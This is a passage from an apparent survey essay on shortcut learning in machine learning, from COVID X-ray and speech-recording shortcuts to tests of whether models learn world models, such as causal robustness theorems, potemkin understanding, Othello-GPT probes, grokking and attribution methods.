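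A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when developers had few X-rays of infected patients and many took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built such a dataset. They combined 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative images from NIH. Their networks did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Valencia, Spain.

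To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers edited the images. X-rays carry a marker that shows which side of the body is which, and its style differed between the two sources. When the researchers pasted in the style more common among the positive images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had less effect. Pfungst had tested Hans in a similar way, by giving the cue at the wrong number and seeing the horse's answer change with it.

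Simpler models also lost performance at new hospitals, so the size of the network did not explain the loss. Training on the Valencia images didn't solve the problem either, even though the positive and negative images came from the same region. DeGrave and colleagues trained their own networks, modeled on published systems, so their results do not show how much any particular published system relied on shortcuts.

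They also warn that some shortcuts still work at another hospital. For example, their networks could tell a patient's sex from the X-ray in both datasets. If infection were more common among men at both places, a network could score well at both by identifying sex, without detecting the disease. Steady performance at a new hospital therefore does not rule out a shortcut, although a drop in performance suggests one.

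How people assemble a dataset strongly affects which shortcuts it contains. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models that each respond to a single suspected shortcut, such as image sharpness. If such a model can separate the positive images from the negative ones, the shortcut exists in that dataset. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection made by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections that medical professionals curated. The result is encouraging, though it covers only the shortcuts they thought to test for.

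### Silence in clinical speech recordings

Researchers have also trained models to detect illness from a person's voice. One study found that a model could identify Alzheimer's disease in a well-known set of recordings with nearly 100% accuracy using only the silent parts. Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, later looked for the same effect in five other datasets. They trained classifiers on full recordings, on the first second alone, and on the stretches where software detected no speech. They report F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine the share of a classifier's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds.

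TORGO is a set of recordings of people with and without dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control. Using one common set of acoustic features, the classifier scored 0.90 on silence and 0.82 on full recordings. The researchers suspected that it was detecting differences in loudness, which may depend on the microphone's position. But when they equalised the loudness, the classifier still scored 0.92 on silence.

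Results on the other datasets are more mixed. In one of the two Parkinson's disease datasets, scores with one set of features fell from 0.87 on full recordings to 0.52 on silence, so the speech clearly mattered there. In the depression dataset, the same features scored 0.66 on full recordings and 0.67 on silence. This near-tie may mean only that the classifier had learned very little from either input, not that it had found a shortcut. Only about a quarter of the participants were depressed, so a classifier that called everybody healthy would score about 0.66 on the averaged F1 that Jouaiti and Ma use.

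TORGO has only 15 speakers, so testing on a fifth of them means testing on about three people. Dysarthria also affects breathing, so the gaps between words may contain some real sign of illness. The fifth dataset contains only people who stutter, so the researchers instead predicted where each recording took place, and scored up to 0.89 from silence alone. This shows that silence can identify the recording site. If a clinic recorded its patients in one room and its healthy volunteers in another, a model could learn to tell the rooms apart.

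### Large vision and language models

Recent work still finds these problems in models trained on millions or billions of varied examples. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the closest counterpart to the scanner tag, the traces that cameras and image compression leave in the pixels, which people mostly cannot see. In a huge collection of captioned images from the web, photographs of football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, presumably because photographers stand far from the players. A model can therefore learn something about a picture's subject from traces of the lens.

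To test whether models use such traces, the researchers gave each category in the image collection ImageNet one of 22 compression settings and varied how consistently images received their category's setting. They trained a network on each version. As the link between category and setting grew strong, accuracy fell on ordinary test images but rose on test images compressed according to the same scheme. The networks also became better at recognising the make of camera, though the researchers had varied only the compression, so the networks seem to have become more sensitive to faint traces in general.

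Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, studied models that answer questions about pictures, looking for shortcuts triggered by something visible in the picture. If a picture shows someone holding an umbrella in bright sunshine, for instance, a model may answer that it is raining. They collected 124 such cases and tested 15 models on them. Every model scored below the 41% expected from guessing, although they answered 64% to 85% of ordinary questions correctly.

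Those low scores are weak evidence of how often shortcuts cause mistakes, because the researchers chose the cases from questions that the model GPT-4o had already got wrong. They started with 11,225 of its errors and could confirm a shortcut in about 1% of them. The true share may be higher, since GPT-4o did the first round of screening and could have missed some shortcuts.

Language models can exploit the habits of the people who write test questions. In a common test, a model reads two sentences and judges whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. People who write contradictions often use words like "not" and "never", so a model can get many answers right from the second sentence alone. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) reports what happened when all the nouns were removed from MNLI, a widely used test of this kind. Models that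 answered without first reasoning step by step kept 36% to 72% of their advantage over guessing. On ANLI, a test designed to fool models, they kept only 14% to 29%.

MNLI is old, so the models might have memorised it. To check, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis prepared 316 new questions, some in the style of MNLI and some without its best-known giveaways. When they removed the nouns, all eight language models kept more of their advantage on the MNLI-style questions. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not" and "never", all seven models they tested kept more of it on the questions without giveaways. This is good evidence that the models use the giveaways. But the models also correctly answered 93% to 98% of the questions without giveaways when no words were removed, so they can manage without them.

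Shortcuts also affect practical advice. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Six recommended walking, although the car has to be there. The study then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly each model favoured walking. This preference fell with distance in much the same way as it did for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense. The need to bring the car lowered the preference by a roughly constant amount of log-odds at every distance. In the six models, this reduction was too small to outweigh a short distance, so they recommended driving only beyond some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

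This resembles the scanner-tag model, in which two cues add up and the larger one determines the output. The seventh model recommended driving at every distance, but its curve had the same shape and started lower. It got the right answer because its preference for walking was weaker.

### Equally good models that fail differently

In the scanner-tag example, a single solution minimizes the average loss, and it relies on the tag. In other problems, many models fit the training and held-out data equally well but behave differently under distribution shift. Researchers call these problems underspecified.

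Suppose that at another training hospital the tag appears on exactly those images that show the shadow. Only the sum of the two weights then affects the predictions, and the loss is smallest when that sum is 1.39. The whole 1.39 could be on the tag, on the shadow, or divided between them in any other way. All these models make the same prediction for every image from that hospital and are right 80% of the time.

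Training usually starts from small random weights. Because the tag and the shadow always occur together, each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays the same. When the two conflict, the finished model will therefore follow whichever started with the larger weight. The developer sees the same scores either way, but at a hospital where the tag is on half the images at random, a model that follows the tag will be right 50% of the time and one that follows the shadow will be right 80% of the time.

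In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues retrained deep networks, changing only the random starting point, and found that networks with nearly equal test scores could differ considerably when conditions changed.

Models with similar scores on a standard test can differ widely in how well they handle misleading cues. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 published models that match images with text. One of their tests uses composite pictures of cars in which the background and a nearby object can both mislead, such as a pickup truck in a city street beside a traffic light. They scored each model on the combination it handled worst. Three models with between 83% and 85% accuracy on ImageNet scored 31%, 74% and 86% on this test. These models differ in design and training data, so the gap need not be due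 to chance in training.

### Whether broader data solves the problem

One reply to much of this evidence is that the training data were too narrow. If the tag predicts disease at only one hospital, a developer can add images from others. Suppose that, in the scanner-tag example, half the patients at the added hospitals are sick and the tag appears on half the images at random. Once these images make up more than a third of the training data, the tag's weight falls below the shadow's 1.39, and the model's prediction depends only on the shadow. Accuracy is then 80% at every hospital, down from 95% at the first, where the tag was useful.

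Yang and colleagues found a similar trade-off. They fine-tuned a model on pictures of many kinds of shortcuts and tested it on other kinds. Its accuracy rose from 35% to 78%, so it had learned something more general than a list of shortcuts to ignore. But its overall performance on ordinary questions fell by 14%.

The arithmetic for the added hospitals assumes that the model cannot tell where an image comes from, but Zech and colleagues showed that networks can identify the source almost perfectly. Such a network could keep using the tag at the first hospital and ignore it elsewhere, and its training would not determine what it does at a hospital it has never seen. Pooling can also create a shortcut, as it did when Mount Sinai had far more pneumonia than NIH. Still, the pooled network scored 0.815 in Indiana, higher than the 0.756 and 0.725 of the networks each trained on one hospital. With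 39 cases the difference may be chance, but it gives no reason to think that pooling did harm there. Pooling did make the network's results on its own test data much better than its results elsewhere.

The amount of data seems to matter less than whether the added data break the misleading link. Stojnić and colleagues found that networks trained on a larger version of ImageNet were more sensitive to traces of compression than those trained on the standard version, apparently because the traces predict the category slightly better in the larger version. They also trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million web images each. The networks that recognised subjects best were trained on the set in which camera settings revealed least about the subject.

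Among the 194 models that match images with text, the number of parameters had almost no correlation with performance on the composite cars (a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 is a perfect match). The amount of training data correlated moderately with performance (0.41). Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about two billion images scored 25 points higher than models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Sarridis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to filtering, but this may overstate its effect, since the two groups of models also differ in design.

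Some misleading links also appear in nearly all the available data. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) argues that people who caption pictures seldom mention what is absent or how objects relate to one another, so billions of captions can still contain few examples of either. Performance on such questions improved so slowly with larger models and datasets that scale alone could not realistically bring it to human level. This is an extrapolation from 32 models of one type, and developers could presumably collect captions that do mention these things. In medicine, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) report in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that the largest models trained on microscope images of tissue still pick up differences between scanners and between laboratories' ways of preparing samples.

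So the reply is partly right, because broader data remove a shortcut if they include enough cases in which it gives the wrong answer. To collect such cases on purpose, someone has to suspect the shortcut. Otherwise, a varied dataset will contain enough of them only by luck. That is more likely for umbrellas in sunshine, which appear fairly often in ordinary photographs, than for a rare fault in a machine that has run safely for years.

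### Prediction and intervention

Broader data do not help when the regularity is real and the mistake is acting on it. The standard example comes from a 1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, with the aim of treating low-risk patients at home. One model learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk. Rich Caruana and colleagues explained in 2015 that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others.

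Asthmatic patients really did die less often, and the prediction would hold at any other hospital that treated them the same way, so asthma was not a shortcut like the scanner tag. The prediction becomes dangerous if a doctor reads "low risk" and sends such a patient home.

Invented figures make the difference plain. Suppose that 5% of asthmatic patients with pneumonia die if they receive intensive care and 20% die if they stay at home, and that the hospital gives all of them intensive care. Among other patients, 10% die. A model trained on the hospital's records learns that P(death | asthma) is 5%, which is correct. The doctor who considers sending a patient home needs, in Pearl's notation, P(death | asthma, do(home)), and that is 20%. The records give the risk under the treatments that patients actually received:

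P(death | asthma) = Σ P(death | asthma, *c*) · P(*c* | asthma)

Here *c* is the kind of care, and the sum runs over all kinds. Sending patients home changes the second factor, so the old total no longer applies. A hospital could safely use the model if it only wanted to forecast its number of deaths under current practice, because it would not be changing that factor.

This can fairly be described as another distribution shift, one that the users cause themselves, but the remedies differ. Deleting the scanner tag from the images leaves a model that relies on the shadow and works everywhere. A model trained on records without asthma, however, still underestimates the risk of sending asthmatic patients home. It predicts about 10%, roughly the same as for other patients, which is half the true risk.

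Adding the treatment to the records may not help either. If every asthmatic patient received intensive care, the data include no asthmatic patients treated at home. If a few stayed at home, doctors probably chose them because they were less ill, and their survival would make home look safer than it is. The developers would need an experiment, or reliable knowledge of how doctors made those choices. Sepsis models can have a related problem when their predictions depend on tests that clinicians ordered because they already suspected sepsis.

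Language models also sometimes answer a question about an intervention as if it were about an association, an error that work cited in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) calls "rung collapse". Training on artificial causal problems can raise scores greatly, but the improvement could come from a shortcut in how the problems were generated.

Safety monitors are especially prone to the asthma problem because operators seldom let a dangerous situation run its course. Suppose the operators of a chemical plant have always opened a cooling valve when the pressure rose quickly. The plant's records will show that quick rises end harmlessly, and a monitor trained on those records to predict accidents will give such rises a low risk score. The score is accurate as long as the operators keep opening the valve. If they stop because they trust the monitor, the score will be too low.

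## Testing whether a system has learned more than surface patterns

A monitor trained on records from the chemical plant whose operators always open the cooling valve would pass any test drawn from the same records. To find out whether it has learned how pressure, valve and accidents depend on one another, its developers can change the conditions, give it a new task that relies on the same knowledge, or examine its internal states. Another question, a mathematical one, is whether a system that has learned only surface patterns could cope with every change of conditions.

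### Robustness and causal models

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if its regret stays small under a wide enough range of distribution shifts. An agent here is anything that makes decisions to get a good outcome, including a classifier that picks a label, and its regret is how much worse it does on average than the best possible decisions would. They showed that an observer could reconstruct the approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone. A causal model states which variables influence which, and how strongly, so it gives the results of interventions as well as ordinary associations.

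The proof needs four main assumptions:

- The agent does well under every local intervention, which is a change to a variable that does not depend on the values of the others, and under every random mixture of such changes.
- The agent knows which change someone has made. This makes its task easier, so any knowledge it needs here it would also need if it had to work out the change for itself.
- Its decision does not affect the variables that determine how good the outcome is. A classifier usually meets this condition, but a controller that opens valves does not.
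- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves. If sounding the alarm were always best, a monitor could do well without knowing anything.

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's decision switches. Suppose a fire monitor has no sensors and knows only what someone has changed in the building. Fires normally break out on 10% of evenings, and the alarm is the better choice whenever the chance of fire is above 25%. An investigator tells the monitor that someone has switched on a faulty heater, and that on a share *r* of these evenings someone lights a fire on purpose. If the heater by itself leads to a fire with probability *q*, the chance of fire is

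*r* + (1 − *r*)·*q*

The investigator raises *r* from zero and records the value at which the monitor switches from silence to alarm. An optimal monitor switches when the total reaches 25%. If that happens at *r* = 6.25%, *q* must be 20%, so the heater doubles the risk. The investigator then repeats the test with a humming lamp. The monitor switches at *r* = 16.7% whether the lamp is on or off, so *q* is 10% in both cases and the lamp does not cause fires. In the full proof, repeating this test with many combinations of variables identifies all the causes that affect the outcome, including causes the agent never observes.

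A real monitor would switch a little too early or too late, so the investigator would get only an approximate *q*. When regret is small, the error in *q* grows in proportion to it. Weak causal links can fail to show up at all. If the heater raised the risk only from 10% to 11%, the switching point would move from 16.7% to 15.7%, and a slightly inaccurate monitor could miss the difference with little regret.

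The theorem also limits what training can achieve. Data on which features go with which labels usually fit several causal models equally well. In that case, no training method can guarantee good decisions under all these shifts from those data alone, because such decisions would be enough to identify the right causal model and the data are not. This is why more X-rays from the hospital with the scanner tag would not help.

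One might object that the conclusion is very close to the assumption, since an agent that does well under every intervention can already answer many questions about interventions, and its answers would naturally contain a causal model. Richens and Everitt still find the result surprising because each answer is only a decision, yet together the decisions determine how variables affect one another all the way back from the outcome. That seems fair, but the theorem shows only that the information is present in the agent's decisions, not that the agent contains or consults anything laid out like a causal diagram.

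Real systems are robust to only some shifts. A fire detector that has worked in five buildings has coped with the differences between those buildings, but the theorem does not cover it. Richens and Everitt expect partly robust agents to have some causal knowledge, but they do not prove this. A system without an accurate causal model must do badly under at least one shift in the set, but the theorem does not identify which one, and that shift might never happen. Richens and Everitt also expected the result to extend to agents whose decisions change the environment, and work cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) claims that it does.

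### Agents with long goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that act repeatedly, such as robots. Here the environment stays the same and the goals vary. Suppose an agent achieves every goal of up to *n* steps with a probability at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible one. Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. An observer can then derive an estimate *P̂* from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

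√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) )

The argument again depends on finding where a choice switches. A robot must try a sticky door 100 times, and its first action commits it to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most *k* times or that it opens more than *k* times. If the door opens on 70% of tries, "more than *k*" is the better choice until *k* reaches 70, when "at most *k*" becomes better. The observer raises *k*, sees the robot's choice change at 70, and concludes that the door opens about 70% of the time.

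For goals of up to 101 steps and a *δ* of 10%, the formula puts this estimate within 7 percentage points of the truth. But for an event with a probability of 0.1%, it allows an error of almost 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the probability. An agent can therefore be very capable without knowing how likely rare events are, which are the events a safety monitor is meant to catch.

The result depends on the agent having goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate outcome of its next action need not contain a world model. It has to pick the action most likely to work, but it doesn't need to encode how likely that is. A detector that only classifies the current recording has no goals with several steps either, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a world model in it.

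An agent can also be good at many goals in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other, because predicting both one step ahead is enough to plan well. Coping with new environments therefore takes more causal knowledge than coping with new goals.

The researchers tried their method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption. The probabilities the method recovered were still accurate on average, and more accurate for agents that could handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but the environment was tiny and the agents could see all of it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to environments the agent can only partly see, and to agents that can handle only simpler combinations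 of goals.

Researchers cannot use either theorem to determine whether a particular language model has a world model, because they cannot check its performance under every shift or for every goal. They have to choose a few informative cases to test.

### Defining a concept and misapplying it

Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions expose the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) points out that language models might misunderstand things in ways that no person would, so a model could pass the exam without understanding the concept.

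They state this formally. An interpretation *f* of a concept marks each possible example as valid or invalid, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if, for every interpretation *f* that people actually hold,

*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S* implies *f* = *f*\*.

A model has potemkin understanding if it answers a keystone correctly but misinterprets the concept. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

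"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether seven models could use concepts they had defined correctly. The models first defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. For the concepts they had defined correctly, they then had to classify examples, produce new ones, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. It then correctly answered that the word did not rhyme.

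The paper reports a "potemkin rate" of 0.55 for classification and 0.40 each for producing and editing. For classification, the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1. The models got about 28% of the classification questions wrong, compared with 40% on each of the other tasks.

In a further test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then judged it in a separate conversation. The judgment contradicted the model's original answer in about 11% of cases. The researchers conclude that the failures come partly from incoherence, not only from consistent misconceptions. The contradiction rate was 32% for GPT-4o but only 2% for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering. Despite this consistency, DeepSeek-R1 got 52% of the editing tasks wrong.

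The study has no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues instead judged from examples that people who understand a concept would not make such mistakes. This is plausible for rhymes but less obvious for deciding whether a post on an internet forum shows a particular psychological bias, a task for which they needed experts to supply the answers. Many students can also recite definitions they cannot apply. The researchers accept that giving a definition may be too weak a test of understanding, so they simulated a stricter one that also required several correct classifications. The share of concepts for which models then answered ten further questions correctly rose only modestly, but ten out of ten is a severe standard, since a model that is right 90% of the time would meet it only 35% of the time.

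Some failures may also have little to do with the concept being tested. Language models process text in chunks, not sounds, so a model could be bad at finding rhymes, which is a real weakness, even if it has learned what a rhyme scheme is.

A second, automated measure included newer reasoning models. Each model wrote five new questions on a concept it had just got right, answered them correctly or, when asked, with a slight error, and then graded its own answers. The grade did not match the answer's intended correctness in 31% of cases, and in 33% for OpenAI's o3-mini. Mancoridis and colleagues call twice this rate a lower bound on potemkins, because a mismatch means that either the answer or the grade is mistaken. But an arithmetic slip or a failed attempt to write a wrong answer can also cause a mismatch, so the figure is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if every mistake is a misunderstanding.

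All these models are well behind those now in use, so the rates may not describe current systems. The argument about exams does not depend on the rates. A high score on a test designed for people shows understanding only if the test was designed to catch the misunderstandings the system might have.

### Planets without gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts planetary orbits had learned the law of gravity. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around a sun and trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in new sequences.

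One method tests how a system extrapolates. Any small set of examples fits many different rules, so a learner has to favour some rules over others. This preference is called its inductive bias. Newtonian mechanics describes a planet by its mass, relative position and relative velocity. A network that has learned this should use those quantities when it learns a new task that depends on them from a few examples. Researchers made 100 small datasets for such tasks, trained a separate copy of the network on each, and compared the copies' predictions on other inputs. The copies often made similar predictions for planets in very different states and different predictions for planets in very similar states.

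They also tried the force itself. According to Newton, the force between a planet and the sun is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses and *r* is the distance. They trained the network further on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on forces from thousands of simulated systems and used a program that searches for a short formula to fit the predictions. It found a different formula for each of five samples, such as cos(cos(2.19 *m*₁)), and none resembled Newton's. A very simple method that averaged the two most similar known cases, but used the true masses, positions and velocities, led the same program to the correct law in all five samples.

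The program probably produced five different formulas because no short formula fits the network's predictions, so it found a different poor fit each time. Apparently one trained network made all the predictions, and if so, it cannot have followed five different laws.

A more basic objection is that the network did not need Newton's law to predict orbits. Johannes Kepler could predict them very accurately from ellipses without knowing about gravity, and the simulation produced positions by solving Kepler's equation. A network that had learned Kepler's regularities could fail this test despite having learned something real about planets. So the experiment is good evidence that the network had not learned Newtonian mechanics, but it does not show that it had learned only surface patterns.

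One could also object that the positions reveal little about a planet's mass, because that mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around a much heavier sun. Vafa and colleagues partly address this by testing a version in which the two bodies had comparable masses, so the paths did reveal mass, but the resulting formula was still wrong. In the test on our solar system, they also scaled the forces in each sequence so that the largest was 1, which removes the masses from the problem, and the predictions were still poor.

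Finally, they tried three large language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five systems, they gave each model 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and asked for the other forces. With Newton's law, one known force is enough to calculate the rest. In the example they print, the planet is at a distance of about 27.0 when the force is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵. At the last position the distance is about 25.6, so the force there is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵ × (27.0/25.6)², or about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Most of the models' predictions were poor, but the models had to recognise for themselves that the numbers were forces, because the prompt did not say so. These models can presumably state Newton's law when asked, so the result looks like another case of knowing a rule and not applying it. The test is small, and newer models may well do better.

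### The board inside Othello-GPT

Behaviour alone doesn't show how a system got its answer, which is one reason to look inside. Othello is convenient for this because the true state of the game is simply the board. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves to predict which moves are legal.

The researchers trained a probe that could read the contents of each square from the network's internal state. This is limited evidence that the network represents the board, because the list of moves determines the board, and a powerful probe could work it out from traces of the moves. A linear probe, which only multiplies numbers by weights and adds them up, is much less able to do so. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that linear probes succeed if discs are labelled as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, instead of as black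 or white.

A successful linear probe shows that the network contains the information, but the network might not use it. To test this, Li and colleagues changed the internal state directly until the probe's output showed a different board, and kept the list of moves the same. The predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even when the board was unlike any in the training data. Since the list of moves had not changed, associations between moves cannot explain this result, so the network's predictions must depend on the internal board.

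Richens and colleagues worry that this kind of argument may be circular, because assuming that a system responds consistently to interventions is practically the same as assuming that it has a causal model. But Li and colleagues observed this consistency on the boards they tested instead of assuming it, and the predictions could have failed to change. The worry does apply to anyone who extends the conclusion to untested boards.

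Vafa and colleagues got a less favorable result from their own Othello networks. Their transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. They then trained copies of it on small invented tasks in which the answer depended only on the board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. A network with no training on Othello moves scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training on Othello had not given the network any tendency to rely on the state of the board.

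They then found a likely reason. When they trained a network to output the whole board, the boards it got wrong often allowed exactly the same legal moves as the right ones. In the small tasks, too, the networks more often confused boards that allowed the same moves. This makes sense because training had rewarded only the prediction of legal moves.

But in another of their experiments, the transformer learned to identify which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the network with no training on Othello moves. It must have learned something useful about the board that the small tasks did not reveal. The two lines of research are therefore compatible, since a network can represent much of the board internally and use it to choose moves, but not rely on it when it has very little data on a new task.

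### Addition on a clock

The clearest case of a network replacing memorised answers with a general method is a small network that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a clock of 113 hours, 100 + 20 = 7. Long after such a network has memorised its training examples, its accuracy on other sums suddenly rises to nearly 100%, which researchers call grokking. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after going on holiday without stopping a training run.

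In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out what such a network had learned. It turned each number into an angle. For some whole number *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The network represented the number *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), did the same for *b*, and combined them using identities familiar from school:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)·cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)·sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)·cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)·sin(*wb*)

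The network then gave each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The score is highest when *c* is the correct sum, and the wrapping needs no separate step because angles wrap too. With *k* = 1 alone, the numbers next to the correct answer would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. The network therefore added the scores for several values of *k*, so that a wrong answer with a high score for one value had a low score for another.

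Nanda and colleagues first noticed that the network's internal states varied in waves with just a few frequencies. To test whether these waves were just a by-product of something else, they removed individual frequencies from the internal states. The network performed worse without the frequencies that the algorithm needs, and equally well or better without the others. The trigonometric account predicted which removals would hurt performance, which a mere correlation would not have done.

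They could also follow the algorithm during training. It grew gradually for a long time before accuracy on new sums jumped, so the test scores did not show a change that was visible inside the network. Beckmann and Queloz add that the network usually becomes simpler as it generalises, meaning that a shorter description of it is enough. This fits the idea that a real pattern compresses the data.

It is unclear how far this case applies to larger systems. The network was tiny, one exact rule covered the whole task, and the researchers could check every possible input. Other researchers later found that modest changes in a network's design could lead it to learn a different algorithm for the same sums. So even perfect performance on a task with a single correct rule does not show which algorithm the network uses.

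### Steering a feature

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on a large language model, Claude 3 Sonnet, using its Golden Gate Bridge feature. They first checked that the feature was most active for that particular bridge. When they then held its activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.

Beckmann and Queloz explain that the intervention was necessary because a network that compresses its data well is bound to have internal states that correlate with things in the world. Finding such a state is therefore unsurprising, but steering shows that the model's output depends on the feature.

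Amplifying the bridge feature to ten times its maximum does not show much about what the feature does in normal use, where it never reaches that level. A feature that simply made words related to the bridge more likely might have had a similar effect. A more informative test would be to switch the feature off while the model answers ordinary questions about the bridge, and see which answers get worse. The intervention on Othello-GPT is stronger evidence because, unlike amplifying the bridge feature, it had a specific correct result. Each altered board allowed certain moves and ruled out others, so the network could have failed in many ways.

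### Many heuristics at once

A network can contain a good mechanism and still get many of its answers in other ways. Vafa and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 that describe the insides of networks as "bags of heuristics". One found many separate rules for particular board positions in a network trained on Othello. The other, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* by Nikankin and colleagues, found units in language models that responded to simple patterns in ordinary arithmetic, such as a result within a certain range, and raised the scores of answers that fitted the pattern. Together these units usually favoured the right answer, though none could do the sum alone.

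Anthropic's researchers described something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the rough size of the answer and another determined that it ended in 5. Together, these left 95 as the only good candidate. In the same year, however, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported that several medium-sized language models add numbers with a trigonometric method similar to the one in the small network. The evidence on arithmetic is mixed, and the same model may well use both kinds of mechanism.

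The difference between heuristics and a world model is also less sharp than the debate about them makes it seem. A system can add two numbers correctly by estimating the sum's rough size and working out its last digit. If a collection of rules covers every case and combines correctly, it works as well as a general procedure. Problems arise in cases with few training examples, where some rules don't apply and others are wrong. Freeborn would call this fractured understanding.

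Interventions are harder to interpret when a system has several mechanisms that can produce the same output. Suppose a fire detector has one mechanism that tracks the build-up of smoke and another that responds to a humming lamp. Disabling the smoke mechanism may change nothing in the laboratory, because the hum still sets off the alarm. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the detector does not use smoke. Conversely, an experiment in a quiet room might show that the smoke mechanism controls the alarm, even though the hum of a fridge sets it off in the next building.

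### What a result licenses

Each kind of test supports a different conclusion, and a failure is often not the exact opposite of a pass.

| Test | What a pass supports | What a failure supports |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the conditions | The system copes with the changes tried and probably with similar ones | It relies on something that this change breaks |
| Applying a defined concept | It can use the concept in cases like those tested | Its correct definition was not good evidence that it could use the concept |
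| Learning a new task from a few examples | The proposed world model guides how it extrapolates | Something else guides it, though it may still hold the relevant information |
| Reading internal states with a probe | The information is present | This probe did not find the information |
| Changing internal states | The output depends on that state for the inputs tried | The state has no effect there, or another mechanism makes up for it |

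Someone deciding whether to rely on a system should usually give more weight to a failure under realistic conditions than to any finding about its internal states. If a detector fails to sound during a real fire in a new building, it matters little that its network represents smoke very well. Knowing this does help developers repair the detector, because it tells them to change how the network uses the information, not just collect more of it.

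A passed test is harder to use than a failed one, because people mostly want to know how a system will behave in conditions that nobody has tried. Evidence about internal states can add information that test scores lack. Suppose two fire detectors have done equally well in ten buildings. In the first detector, researchers have found an internal state that tracks the build-up of smoke, and suppressing it stops the alarm in all ten buildings. In the second, they have found only rules tied to particular rooms. The first detector is more likely to work in an eleventh building, but it could still fail, because the network may have other mechanisms that none of the ten buildings activated. Its developers could reduce this risk by staging fires with materials missing from the training data and repeating both the alarm test and the suppression test on each.

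## What explanation methods reveal and what they miss

Explanation methods are quicker than suppressing an internal state and restaging fires in many buildings. They are used to identify which inputs or internal states led a model to its output. The most common kind, attribution, gives each input a score for how much it contributed.

### How attribution scores an input

The simplest attribution method, occlusion, removes a feature and records how far the output falls. In the scanner-tag classifier, the log-odds of disease are 2.94*t* + 1.39*s*, where *t* and *s* are 1 if the tag and the shadow are present and −1 if they are absent. To remove the tag, the method has to replace *t* with another value. Half of the hospital's images carry the tag, so the average of *t* is 0. For an image with both features, substituting that average lowers the log-odds by 2.94, and doing the same for the shadow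 lowers them by 1.39. If the method instead substituted −1, the value for an image without a tag, the tag would score 5.89. Readers therefore need to know the replacement value to interpret a score.

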